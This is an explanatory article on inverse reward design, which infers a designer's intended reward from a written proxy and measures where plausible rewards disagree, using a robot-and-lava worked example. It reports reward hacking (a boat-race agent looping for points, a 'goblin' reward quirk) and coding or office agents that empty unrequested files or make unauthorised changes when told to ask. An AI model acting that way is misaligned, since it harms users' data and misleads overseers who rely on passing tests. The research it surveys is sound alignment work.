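# Using uncertainty about a reward function to find where it departs from what its designer intended

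## Why written reward functions fail in new situations

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a machine does, so that a computer can search for behaviour with a high total. Engineers use reward functions to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. The designer writes the function with certain situations in mind, but the machine later operates in others. One line of research treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it. Many different reward functions usually fit that evidence. The designer's specification is ambiguous where different behaviour scores highest under different functions.

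*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting to the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Rob behaves well in her tests. Then Rob comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava, so Rob drives through it.

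Some vocabulary makes the failure easier to pin down. The *environment* is everything Rob operates in: the states the world can be in, the actions open to Rob, and what each action leads to. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the path that results from following it. A *feature* is some measurable property of a trajectory, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Alice's reward is *linear*, meaning that it multiplies each feature $\phi_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

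$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

The function Alice wrote is the *proxy reward*. The *intended reward*, which papers often call the true reward, is the one that would rank behaviour as she wants in every situation. The lawns and paths she had in mind are the *training environment*.

Suppose Alice's proxy gives −1 for each dirt square, −3 for each grass square, 0 for each lava square and +20 for the target. A short route to the target crosses four squares of dirt and four of lava, for a total of 16. A detour crosses ten squares of dirt, for a total of 10, so the proxy favours the route through lava. If Alice's intended weight on lava is −50, the short route is worth −184, and Rob loses 194 points by taking it instead of the detour. That loss, measured in intended reward against the best available behaviour, is the *regret*. A situation like this one, where following the proxy gives behaviour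 the designer would reject, is an *edge case*.

This could go wrong even if Alice did not feel strongly about lava, because the detour is better at any lava weight below −1.5. But no trajectory in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero there, and weights of 0, −2 and −50 produce exactly the same driving. Alice could not have told these weights apart however many tests she ran there.

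Regret measures only how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. If Rob takes a twelve-square detour when a ten-square one was available, its regret is 2, even though it has done something useful. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to judging AI systems only against the best case because this does not distinguish behaviour that merely falls short from behaviour that leaves people worse off than if nobody had switched the machine on.

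### Side effects and reward hacking

The lava is an example of a *negative side effect*: the designer left out a consideration, and the machine causes harm by ignoring it while doing what the reward describes. A less dramatic, recent example involves a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs commands on a computer. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to append one file to another and renumber the lines, on the condition that running the script twice should not append the same material twice. The agent merged the files correctly, but it met the condition by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to touch. A test of the merged file still passes, because it checks only what its writer thought to check. The test serves the same role as Alice's proxy, even though nobody wrote a reward function by hand here.

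Frontier agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that each task was built to detect. Chen and colleagues built the tasks by rewording ordinary ones until a weaker agent both completed them and caused the harm, and then kept the best-rated candidates. The result shows that tasks built this way can also lead stronger agents to cause harm, but it is not an estimate of how often agents damage files in ordinary use.

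*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes at the question with 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks, also designed around traps but not filtered in this way. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included a change that the user had not authorised, with individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. The rate reached 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding a colleague's email when two messages with the same subject sit in the thread. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, and often they picked one and sent it. (The measure counts unauthorised changes and takes no account of how much harm they did.)

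*Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which the designer thought of what matters and chose a measure for it, but the measure stops tracking the goal once a machine optimises it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the general principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines start aiming for it.

The flaw in a reward function can be small, as a case from ChatGPT shows. To train a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI used a reward signal that was meant to pick out good answers but happened to favour metaphors about mythical creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and further training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company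 retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more frequent again.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective once they have seen the problem. Designers have more difficulty seeing the problem beforehand.

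When the reward is linear, the algebra of reward hacking is as simple as in the lava example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give Rob two sensors, each of which labels the terrain. In the training environment the two always agree, so $\phi_1 = \phi_2$, and the reward depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Alice sees no difference however she divides a given total weight between the sensors. Then Rob meets a terrain that one sensor labels as the target and the other as grass. Where Rob goes now depends on the split, which Alice chose arbitrarily. Similarly, in many games, points and winning go together until somebody finds a way to get points without winning.

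The best-known example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and is one of a collection of such episodes in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers rewarded an agent with the game's own score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. With the targets laid out slightly differently, or with no lagoon, the same reward would probably have produced ordinary racing. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward function can be called good or bad only in relation to a particular environment.

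Rewarding only the goal often fails to teach an agent anything. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents do this too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore reward the score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an agent rewarded for intermediate steps has reason to keep pursuing them.

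Bad outcomes can also have causes other than the reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in a small text version of the boat race. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single reward square. The prompt never stated the goal, but telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its score on the intended measure only from about −9 to 22. A reasoning model from the same family reached 48 without that instruction. Much of that gap must come from the models' ability to make and carry out a plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that a failure may come from the specification, learning, execution or a mixture, and that one has to trace it before blaming the objective. Better information about the intended reward helps with specification failures and may do nothing for the others.

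### Putting probabilities on reward functions

If several reward functions fit what the designer wrote, a probability distribution over them can express how plausible each one is. Each candidate gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule updates each candidate's probability by multiplying it by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were the intended reward, then rescaling so that the total is one again. The resulting distribution is the *reward posterior*, and the set of candidates that get any probability is the *hypothesis space*.

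Suppose there are three equally likely candidates for what Alice wants: she dislikes grass and is indifferent to lava, she dislikes both, or she likes grass. Her written reward keeps Rob off the lawn. Suppose she would be equally likely to write it under the first two candidates, and only a tenth as likely under the third. The probabilities then become roughly 48%, 48% and 5%. This nearly rules out that she likes grass, but the first two candidates are still equally likely, so whether she dislikes lava remains open. A single best guess would hide that uncertainty, while a posterior preserves it. Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on this example, relies on the same reasoning.

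The even split over lava is what statisticians call *epistemic* uncertainty, which evidence can remove. One remark from Alice about lava would nearly settle it. Her answers are also noisy, and this *aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much evidence Rob collects. Suppose Rob shows her two routes of almost equal merit, and she picks the slightly better one seven times in ten. A thousand more answers would establish that rate very accurately, but the next answer would be as hard to predict as before.

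Someone who used inconsistent answers to find ambiguity would study near-ties, where the choice hardly matters. They would miss the lava, because Alice has never given an answer about it.

### Knowing what one wants without having specified it

Alice knows she doesn't want her robot in the lava, so it may seem odd to say that she is uncertain about her own wishes. But she hasn't written down that wish or the others like it.

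In their November 2026 paper on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues distinguish *empirical uncertainty*, which is ignorance of facts about the world, from *specification uncertainty*, which remains even when the designer has all the facts. They suppose that a person could, given enough time, express their preferences as a computer program. Before doing that work, the person doesn't know which program they will end up with, so there is still a distribution of possible programs. In their model, all uncertainty about the intended reward is specification uncertainty.

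One of their examples is a player of the building game Minecraft who has a particular city in mind and would recognise it at once. But a cell-by-cell description of a world of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each with one of 440 possible contents, takes a billion entries, or nearly nine billion bits. Patterns in the city would shorten the description a good deal, but it would still be far longer than anything the player is likely to write.

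In their earlier paper, from March 2026, Marklund and the same two colleagues turn this into a bound. If a designer conveys preferences in a message of $k$ bits, the proxy reward built from that message can contain at most $k$ bits of information about the intended reward. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can distinguish at most about a million candidates. The researchers also argue that making a sufficiently capable system safe would take an impractically large number of bits if it pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. That conclusion depends on their model's assumptions that simple or random behaviour is safe and that the danger comes from great competence. The bound doesn't depend on those assumptions, so it applies to Alice as much as to a superintelligence.

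The assumption that the designer had one intended reward function all along is open to doubt. People do not always have settled preferences about situations they have never imagined. When asked, they may decide on the spot, and might have decided differently on another day. This hardly matters in the lava example, but in subtler cases the single intended reward is a simplification that makes the mathematics easier.

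It also matters whether a distribution represents the designer's uncertainty or the machine's. Marklund and colleagues mean the designer's. A robot like Rob computes its own distribution, using a starting point and a set of possible reward functions that its designer chose. That distribution is therefore part of the system under evaluation and can be wrong. If the designer allowed only reward functions that ignore lava, Rob's distribution would wrongly show no uncertainty about lava.

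Since nobody can write out the whole intended reward, researchers try to find the missing parts that would change what the machine does. They first infer which rewards the designer could plausibly have intended, given the one the designer wrote. They then measure how much those rewards disagree about a given situation, and search for situations where acting on the wrong one would be harmful. They can ask the designer about those situations or, if the designer can't answer in time, make the machine choose behaviour that is acceptable under most of the plausible rewards.

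## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

The earlier calculation about Alice's lawn assumed, without giving a reason, that Alice would be only a tenth as likely to write her proxy if she liked grass. Inverse reward design is a way to calculate such ratios. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in the training environment, as judged by the intended reward, the more likely a designer is to write it. Alice may have put odd numbers into her reward function, but she watched Rob drive around and was content with what she saw, so those numbers are evidence of what she intended only through the driving they produced.

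The machine is given a reward function and has to infer what the engineer who wrote it wanted. This reverses ordinary reward design, in which the engineer knows what she wants and looks for a reward function that will make a machine do it.

### The designer model

The calculation needs a description of the training environment $M$, a list of the proxies Alice could have written, and a model of how Rob would behave in $M$ under each one. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights in a proxy and $w$ for a candidate set of intended weights. When Rob follows $\tilde w$, its route has certain feature totals, such as four cells of dirt and none of grass. Call these totals $\tilde\phi$, taking averages if Rob's behaviour is partly random. If $w$ is what Alice really wants, the probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

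$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)$$

The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$, the same weighted sum as before, is the intended reward Rob can expect to earn in $M$ by following the proxy. The proxy's own weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they cause.

The number $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. If $\beta$ is zero, she picks a proxy at random, so her choice carries no information. As $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to always writing the best proxy on the list. For values in between, she makes mistakes, but a mistake becomes exponentially less likely the more intended reward it loses. Somebody has to choose $\beta$, and it has no natural scale, since doubling every intended weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) warn in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that it may need tuning for each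 application. If $\beta$ is too low, the method learns too little from Alice's choice, and if it is too high, the method can overfit by treating her mistakes as deliberate.

Bayes' rule turns the model round:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tilde w'}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi')$$

Here $P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability of $w$ before the evidence came in. The *normalising constant* $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every proxy $\tilde w'$ that Alice could have written, so that the probabilities of her choices sum to one. It is called a constant because it does not depend on which proxy she chose, but it does change with $w$, so it has to stay in the formula.

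Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Rob likewise interprets Alice's proxy by comparing it with the ones she could have chosen instead.

All this assumes that Rob knows which environment Alice had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and has engineers adjust a household robot's rewards until it behaves well in them. That company has a record of its training environment. If the environment existed only in the designer's head, somebody has to guess what was in it. Hadfield-Menell also points out that designers don't choose test environments at random. They tend to include the things they think matter, and the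 model doesn't use whatever could be learned from that choice.

### A worked example

This example uses a smaller version of Alice's problem, with new numbers. Each cell of dirt is worth −1 point. Each cell of grass is worth either −3 or −1, and the prior gives the two values equal probability. In training, Rob can reach the target over four cells of dirt or two cells of grass. Alice has only two proxies to choose from, one that sends Rob over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she chooses the first. $\beta$ is 1. The reward for reaching the target is the same on both routes, so it cancels.

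If grass is worth −3, the dirt route scores −4 and the grass route −6. The probability that Alice writes the dirt proxy is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or 0.88. If grass is worth −1, the grass route scores −2, so writing the dirt proxy is a mistake. Under the model, Alice makes it with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2})$, or 0.12.

| Intended value of a grass cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability of writing the dirt proxy | Posterior |
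|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last two columns match only because the prior was even and the two likelihoods happen to sum to one. The posterior for −3 depends a good deal on $\beta$. It would be 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.98 with $\beta = 2$.

The posterior also depends on the list of proxies. Suppose Alice could have written any of nine proxies that send Rob over the grass, and still only one that sends it over the dirt. The posterior for −3 then rises to 0.97, because a careless choice would probably have been one of the nine. Nobody can list all the reward functions an engineer might have come up with, so whoever builds the method has to make up a list.

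The example can also include lava, which may be worth −10, −2 or −1 per cell, with a prior probability of one third each. Alice's proxy values lava at −1, the same as dirt, perhaps because her code counts everything that isn't grass as dirt. Neither training route crosses any lava, so its weight drops out of the formula and the three values keep their prior probabilities, whereas taking the proxy literally would imply that lava is worth −1. Combining grass and lava gives six candidates. The three with grass at −3 have a posterior probability of about 0.29 each, and the three with grass at −1 have about 0.04 each.

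All of Rob's information about lava therefore comes from the prior, which in this example is already rather well informed because it rules out lava being pleasant. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that under the symmetrical bell-curve prior he and his colleagues used, an unfamiliar terrain was as likely to be a magic carpet to the gold as something catastrophic.

An engineer who never thought of lava probably wouldn't have built a separate feature for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which each kind of terrain produces 50 sensor readings, scattered around averages typical of that terrain. In one variant, they made the proxy by fitting a linear function to 1,000 sampled readings from dirt, grass and target cells. This function also gives lava some value, even if nobody meant it to. Many other sets of weights lead to the same driving on the familiar terrains but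 give lava different values, and the posterior assigns them roughly equal probability.

Inference was harder when the proxy reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead. The classifier had already forced every cell into one of the familiar categories, and the method had to find linear rewards over the raw readings that would reproduce the routes planned from those labels.

### Why the normalising constant is expensive

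In the grass example, the dirt route contains no grass, so the numerator $e^{-4}$ is the same for both candidates. Without $Z(w)$, the posterior would have stayed at 50–50. Rob learned about grass only by comparing the route Alice got with the other route she could have had.

Most of the computation goes into that comparison. Each term in $Z(w)$ requires the behaviour that some other proxy would have produced, and finding it means solving a planning problem. With ten features and five possible weights for each, there are nearly ten million proxies. At one second per plan, a computer would take 113 days to plan for them all. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies.

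Statisticians call a problem like this *doubly intractable*. Besides $Z(w)$, the posterior has its own total over all candidate intended rewards, which is usually also too large to compute. The Metropolis algorithm is a standard way to avoid computing this second total. It moves between candidates, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability, and uses only the ratio of two candidates' probabilities, in which the second total cancels. $Z(w)$ does not cancel because it differs between candidates.

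Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One is to sample some proxies and add up the terms for those alone. The behaviour a sampled proxy leads to doesn't depend on $w$, so the computer can plan once for each proxy, store the feature totals, and reuse them for every candidate intended reward. The researchers found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself among the proxies. They give no reason, but a plausible one is that if no sampled proxy leads to behaviour that is good by $w$, the sum understates how well Alice could have done, which makes her actual proxy look like a better choice under $w$ than it was. Including $w$ puts at least one good alternative in the sum, but requires solving an extra planning problem for each candidate.

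The other approximation borrows from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. Rob works out what it would do in the training environment under the proxy, pretends that an expert gave it $\beta$ demonstrations of that behaviour, and infers a reward from them. If Alice is a good designer, Rob pretends to have seen many demonstrations, and if she is a poor one, only a few. The normalising constant becomes

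$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\xi$ runs over all the trajectories possible in the training environment. The comparison is now with everything Rob could have done, whether or not any proxy would have made it do so. In the grass example, with its two routes and one proxy for each, this makes no difference. Add a pointless dirt route of six cells that neither proxy would choose, and the posterior for −3 changes from 0.88 to 0.87. The two can come further apart where there are many possible trajectories that no sensible proxy would produce.

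Turning the proxy back into demonstrations does, in a sense, give up the advantage of having a written reward. This is deliberate, because the method assumes the proxy is only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment. A written reward can still be easier to supply than a demonstration, especially for a robot arm with seven joints. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same reasoning to other kinds of evidence, including comparisons between behaviours and a person pushing a robot away or switching it off. They treat each as a choice made by a roughly rational person, often without meaning to communicate anything.

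### Shifting every feature by a constant

The normalising constant also keeps the posterior the same when a candidate reward function adds an equal amount to every route's score. Suppose that Rob's starting cell is grass, so that every route includes one more grass cell. With grass at −3, the dirt route now scores −7 and the grass route −9. With grass at −1, the scores are −5 and −3. The dirt route is still 2 points ahead in the first case and 2 points behind in the second, so the likelihoods are still 0.88 and 0.12, and the posterior does not change.

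If Rob compared only the numerators, $e^{-7}$ and $e^{-5}$, it would assign −3 a posterior of 0.12 and conclude that grass probably carries only a small penalty. The only reason would be that Rob crossed a grass cell when following Alice's proxy, even though it would have had to cross one under any proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the totals for every trajectory shift by the same vector $\phi_0$, the best trajectory under any linear reward stays the best. The numerator and every term in $Z(w)$ gain the same factor, $\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_0)$, which cancels. The proof also covers the demonstration approximation. A reward function therefore doesn't become more probable by scoring all behaviour highly, and an engineer can count features from any convenient zero point without affecting what the method infers. For the same reason, the evidence can't determine the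 zero point of the reward, which later causes trouble for a planner that looks for the worst case among several plausible rewards.

### Combining proxies written for different environments

Designers usually have more than one environment to worry about. The normal practice is to look for a single reward function that works in all of them, which can mean fixing the behaviour in one environment and breaking it in another, over and over. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and leave the combining to Bayes' rule. If the designer writes each proxy with only the intended reward and that one environment in mind, the likelihoods multiply:

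$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N, M_1,\dots,M_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Suppose Alice also wrote a proxy for a second yard, where Rob can cross either four cells of dirt or one cell of lava, and that this proxy too sends Rob over the dirt. With $\beta$ at 1 and one proxy per route again, the probability that she would write it is nearly 1 if lava is worth −10, 0.12 if it is worth −2 and 0.05 if it is worth −1. The probabilities of these three lava values therefore change from one third each to 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04. The second yard has no grass, so it doesn't change the probabilities of the grass values.

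The proxy for the second yard might give lava a weight of −30, while the first gave it −1. The method treats each proxy only as evidence about good behaviour in its own yard, and the first yard's −1 isn't evidence about anything. The method therefore doesn't need to average the two weights, which would make no sense.

Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. In one study, 30 people designed rewards for five small grid worlds. In the other, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each participant designed both separate proxies and a single joint one. Across the two studies, separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen.

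Some of that improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from writing the proxies separately. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the joint proxies, treating each as though its designer had written it separately for every environment. This lowered the regret of the joint proxies in the grid worlds, but separate proxies still did better, both there and with the arm.

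Separate design had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds the trade-off was trivial, and with all five the designer had to think about everything at once anyway, so the two methods performed about equally well. Separate design saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, though its regret was lower in all four cases.

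In some environments, many different reward functions produce the desired route. People found it easier to design rewards for these environments, but those rewards did worse in new environments, because getting the route right had ruled out so few reward functions. An engineer who picks convenient test cases will finish sooner but learn less about what the robot should do elsewhere.

However, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route the robot should take, so that everyone was aiming at the same thing and the researchers could measure regret. The studies therefore show that people can find weights for behaviour they can already see, but real designers also have to decide what good behaviour would be. The multiplication above also assumes that the proxies' errors are independent. An engineer who starts each new proxy by copying the last one will tend to repeat its mistakes, and the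 formula will count the repetition as new evidence.

### Attempts to scale the inference up

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified planning as the bottleneck, and much of the later work is aimed at reducing the amount of planning. Mindermann and colleagues have the designer choose from a few reward functions instead of writing one freely. $Z(w)$ then has only a few terms, and the computer can plan for a pool of proxies in advance. To compare this with the full method, in which the designer picks from every available reward function, they had to cut the number of candidate rewards from their usual million to 10,000. The test problems had 20 features and were either a ten-by-ten grid or a one-step choice among 100 flights.

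Alice has to be able to write her proxy, but the candidates for the intended reward can take a different form, because the model connects the two only through behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues also used choices among purely linear proxies to infer intended rewards with hundreds of interaction terms, in which the value of one feature depends on another. The designers were simulated, though, and made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed.

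He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply the model to a simulated car that changes lanes. They represent the posterior with sampled reward functions and update it each time the designer supplies a new proxy. To choose which environment to show the designer next, they have to plan for every sampled reward in every candidate environment, so 1,000 rewards and 100 environments would make 100,000 planning problems. They could solve these in large batches because the car's motion and rewards were smooth functions, which a gradient-based planner can handle. They note that this won't work for planning problems in general, and that training an agent from scratch by reinforcement learning for each reward would be intractable.

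A designer may realise halfway through that a feature is missing. He and Dragan then recompute the posterior from every proxy received so far, adding a weight for the new feature. If Alice adds a lava feature after her first round of tests, her old proxies still count as evidence about dirt and grass, and the lava weight starts from its prior.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *Active Inverse Reward Design*, said that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where inverse reward design originated, had tried to scale the method up, and "it proved challenging to get working". He was commenting on Armstrong's forum post *Immobile AI makes a move* (17 September 2021). Shah didn't say what went wrong, so his remark is weak evidence about whether the obstacle was planning, the neural networks or something more basic. Adam Gleave replied that Bayesian methods for learning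 from demonstrations or comparisons would also have the useful ingredient, an explicit distribution over reward functions, and Shah agreed.

Progress on learning from demonstrations is relevant here because the demonstration approximation turns a proxy reward into demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations also has the same bottleneck. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard approach solves a planning problem at every step, possibly thousands of times. Spreading the work over many processors has limited benefit, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) reports a peak speed-up of 4.79 times.

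Bajgar and colleagues' solution is to run the calculation in the other direction. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting back takes little more than a subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the action's Q-value minus the highest Q-value available in the next state $s'$, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. A method can therefore search over Q-values, check how well each set explains the demonstrations, and then compute the rewards.

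*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a neural network that learns an approximate posterior instead of sampling from the exact one. Earlier Bayesian methods were mostly limited to small finite problems or a handful of continuous dimensions. This one handled a lunar-lander simulation, highway driving and two Atari games, and it is the first to infer a distribution over rewards from raw pixels. A previous fast method kept only a single estimate of the Q-values, which made its posterior over rewards too narrow to be of much use for finding ambiguity.

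The experiments used expert demonstrations and no written proxies, so they don't show how well the technique would work for inverse reward design. In the worked example, the odds on lava stayed at the prior automatically because the formula multiplied the lava weight by zero. With a neural network they might not, because training shapes the posterior only in the states the network receives. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the expert never visited, such as those from the learning agent's own attempts. But Alice's training environment has no lava, so someone would have to think of lava before the network could learn to be uncertain about it.

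## Measuring how far plausible rewards disagree about a situation

Under the posterior from the worked example, lava might be very bad or only slightly bad. To find the situations where this difference matters, Alice needs to score each one by how much the plausible rewards disagree about it. Researchers have used several scoring methods, which can rank the same situations quite differently.

In the example, a cell of dirt is always worth −1. A cell of lava is worth −10, −2 or −1, with probability one third each, and a cell of grass is worth −3 with probability 0.88 or −1 with probability 0.12. Alice's proxy assigns lava −1, the same as dirt. In each of the four situations below, Rob chooses between two routes. Situation A is the yard where Alice trained Rob.

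| Situation | Routes | Possible values of the grass or lava route | Value of the dirt route | Route the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 dirt or 2 grass | −6 or −2 | −4 | dirt |
| B | 2 lava or 9 dirt | −20, −4 or −2 | −9 | lava |
| C | 4 lava or 2 dirt | −40, −8 or −4 | −2 | dirt |
| D | 2 lava or 3 dirt | −20, −4 or −2 | −3 | lava |

### Variance of a behaviour's reward

The simplest score measures how much the value of a trajectory $\xi$ varies across the posterior:

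$$\mathrm{Var}_w\left[w^\top\phi(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_w\left[(w^\top\phi(\xi))^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top\phi(\xi)\right]\right)^2$$

B's lava route is worth −8.67 on average, so its variance is (400 + 16 + 4)/3 − 75.1, or 64.9. C's lava route crosses twice as many cells, so its variance is four times as large, 259.6. Using variance alone would raise a false alarm about C, because the dirt route there is best under every candidate. Even if lava is only as bad as dirt, four cells of lava are worse than two of dirt.

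One could score only the route that the proxy favours. C would then not be flagged, because the value of dirt is certain. But A would not be flagged either, because the proxy's route there is also over dirt and has no variance. That route may still be wrong, since the value of the grass Rob would pass up is uncertain.

Variance also depends on the zero point of the reward, which the evidence can't determine. If Rob's starting cell in A were lava, both routes would gain a variance of 16.2, but the choice between them wouldn't change. Taking the variance of the *difference* between two routes removes this dependence, because the shared cell's reward cancels. In C, the difference still has a variance of 259.6, so solving the problem there also requires leaving out any route that isn't best under any plausible reward.

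### Disagreement about which behaviour is best

Another approach is to plan separately for each plausible reward and see whether the plans agree. Let $p(\xi)$ be the posterior probability that $\xi$ is the best available trajectory. The chance that two reward functions drawn independently from the posterior favour different trajectories is

$$1 - \sum_{\xi} p(\xi)^2$$

A scores 1 − 0.88² − 0.12², or 0.21. In B, dirt is best if lava is worth −10 and lava is best otherwise, so the score is 1 − (1/3)² − (2/3)², or 0.44. D also scores 0.44, although there dirt is best if lava is worth either −10 or −2. C correctly scores zero.

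This score uses only the ranking of trajectories under each candidate, so the candidates don't need to share a unit or a zero point. But it also treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one. If the candidate value of −10 for lava were replaced by −1.6, with −2 and −1 unchanged, D would still score 0.44, even though Rob could then lose at most one point there.

### Expected regret of the proxy's behaviour

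Averaging the proxy's regret over the posterior takes the size of the loss into account. With $\xi_{\tilde w}$ for the trajectory the proxy favours, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{\xi} w^\top\phi(\xi) - w^\top\phi(\xi_{\tilde w})\right]$$

In A, Rob takes the dirt route and loses 2 points if grass is worth −1, which has probability 0.12, so the expected regret is 0.12 × 2, or 0.24. In B it crosses the lava and loses 11 points if lava is worth −10 and nothing otherwise, so the expected regret is 11/3, or 3.67. The proxy's route in C is always best, so the expected regret is 0. In D, crossing the lava loses 17 points if lava is worth −10, 1 point if it is worth −2 and nothing if it is worth −1, so the expected regret is 18/3, or 6.0. Expected regret therefore distinguishes B from D, which could not be done using disagreement.

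The score measures how much reward Rob can expect to lose by obeying the proxy literally. If Rob instead planned with the average of the plausible rewards, under which a cell of lava is worth −4.33, it would take the dirt in D, and its expected regret would fall from 6.0 to 0.33. In B it would still cross the lava, because crossing is worth −8.67 on average and the alternative is worth −9, so its expected regret would stay at 3.67. The written reward therefore fails worse in D, but B is harder for a robot that already takes its uncertainty into account.

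Expected regret assumes that a point means the same thing under every candidate. In the example, every candidate gives a cell of dirt a weight of −1, so a point is always one cell of dirt. Without a fixed unit like this, multiplying all of one candidate's weights by a hundred would make it dominate the average, even though the same behaviour would still be optimal under it.

### Information gain from the designer's answer

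If Rob can ask Alice which of two routes she prefers, a situation can also be scored by how much her answer is likely to reveal. The standard measure of uncertainty about an answer $q$ is its *entropy*, $H(q) = -\sum_q P(q)\log_2 P(q)$, which is one bit for the toss of a fair coin and zero for something certain. The information gain is

$$I(w;q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right]$$

$H(q)$ is Rob's total uncertainty about what Alice will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if Rob knew her intended reward, because she sometimes makes mistakes or finds the options equally good. The difference is the part of Rob's uncertainty that comes from not knowing what she wants.

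If Alice never makes mistakes, the subtracted term is zero whenever one route is strictly better. In A she picks dirt with probability 0.88, so the entropy is 0.16 + 0.37, or 0.53 bits. In B and D the probabilities are one third and two thirds, so the entropy is 0.53 + 0.39, or 0.92 bits. In C Rob already knows the answer, so the gain is 0.

To see why the subtraction is necessary, suppose Rob shows Alice two dirt routes of exactly three cells each. She has no reason to prefer either, so she chooses at random and $H(q)$ is one bit, more than in any of the four situations. But Rob would learn nothing about grass or lava from her answer. The subtracted term is also one bit, so the score is zero. As Mindermann and colleagues point out, a method that maximises $H(q)$ alone selects for noise in the answers.

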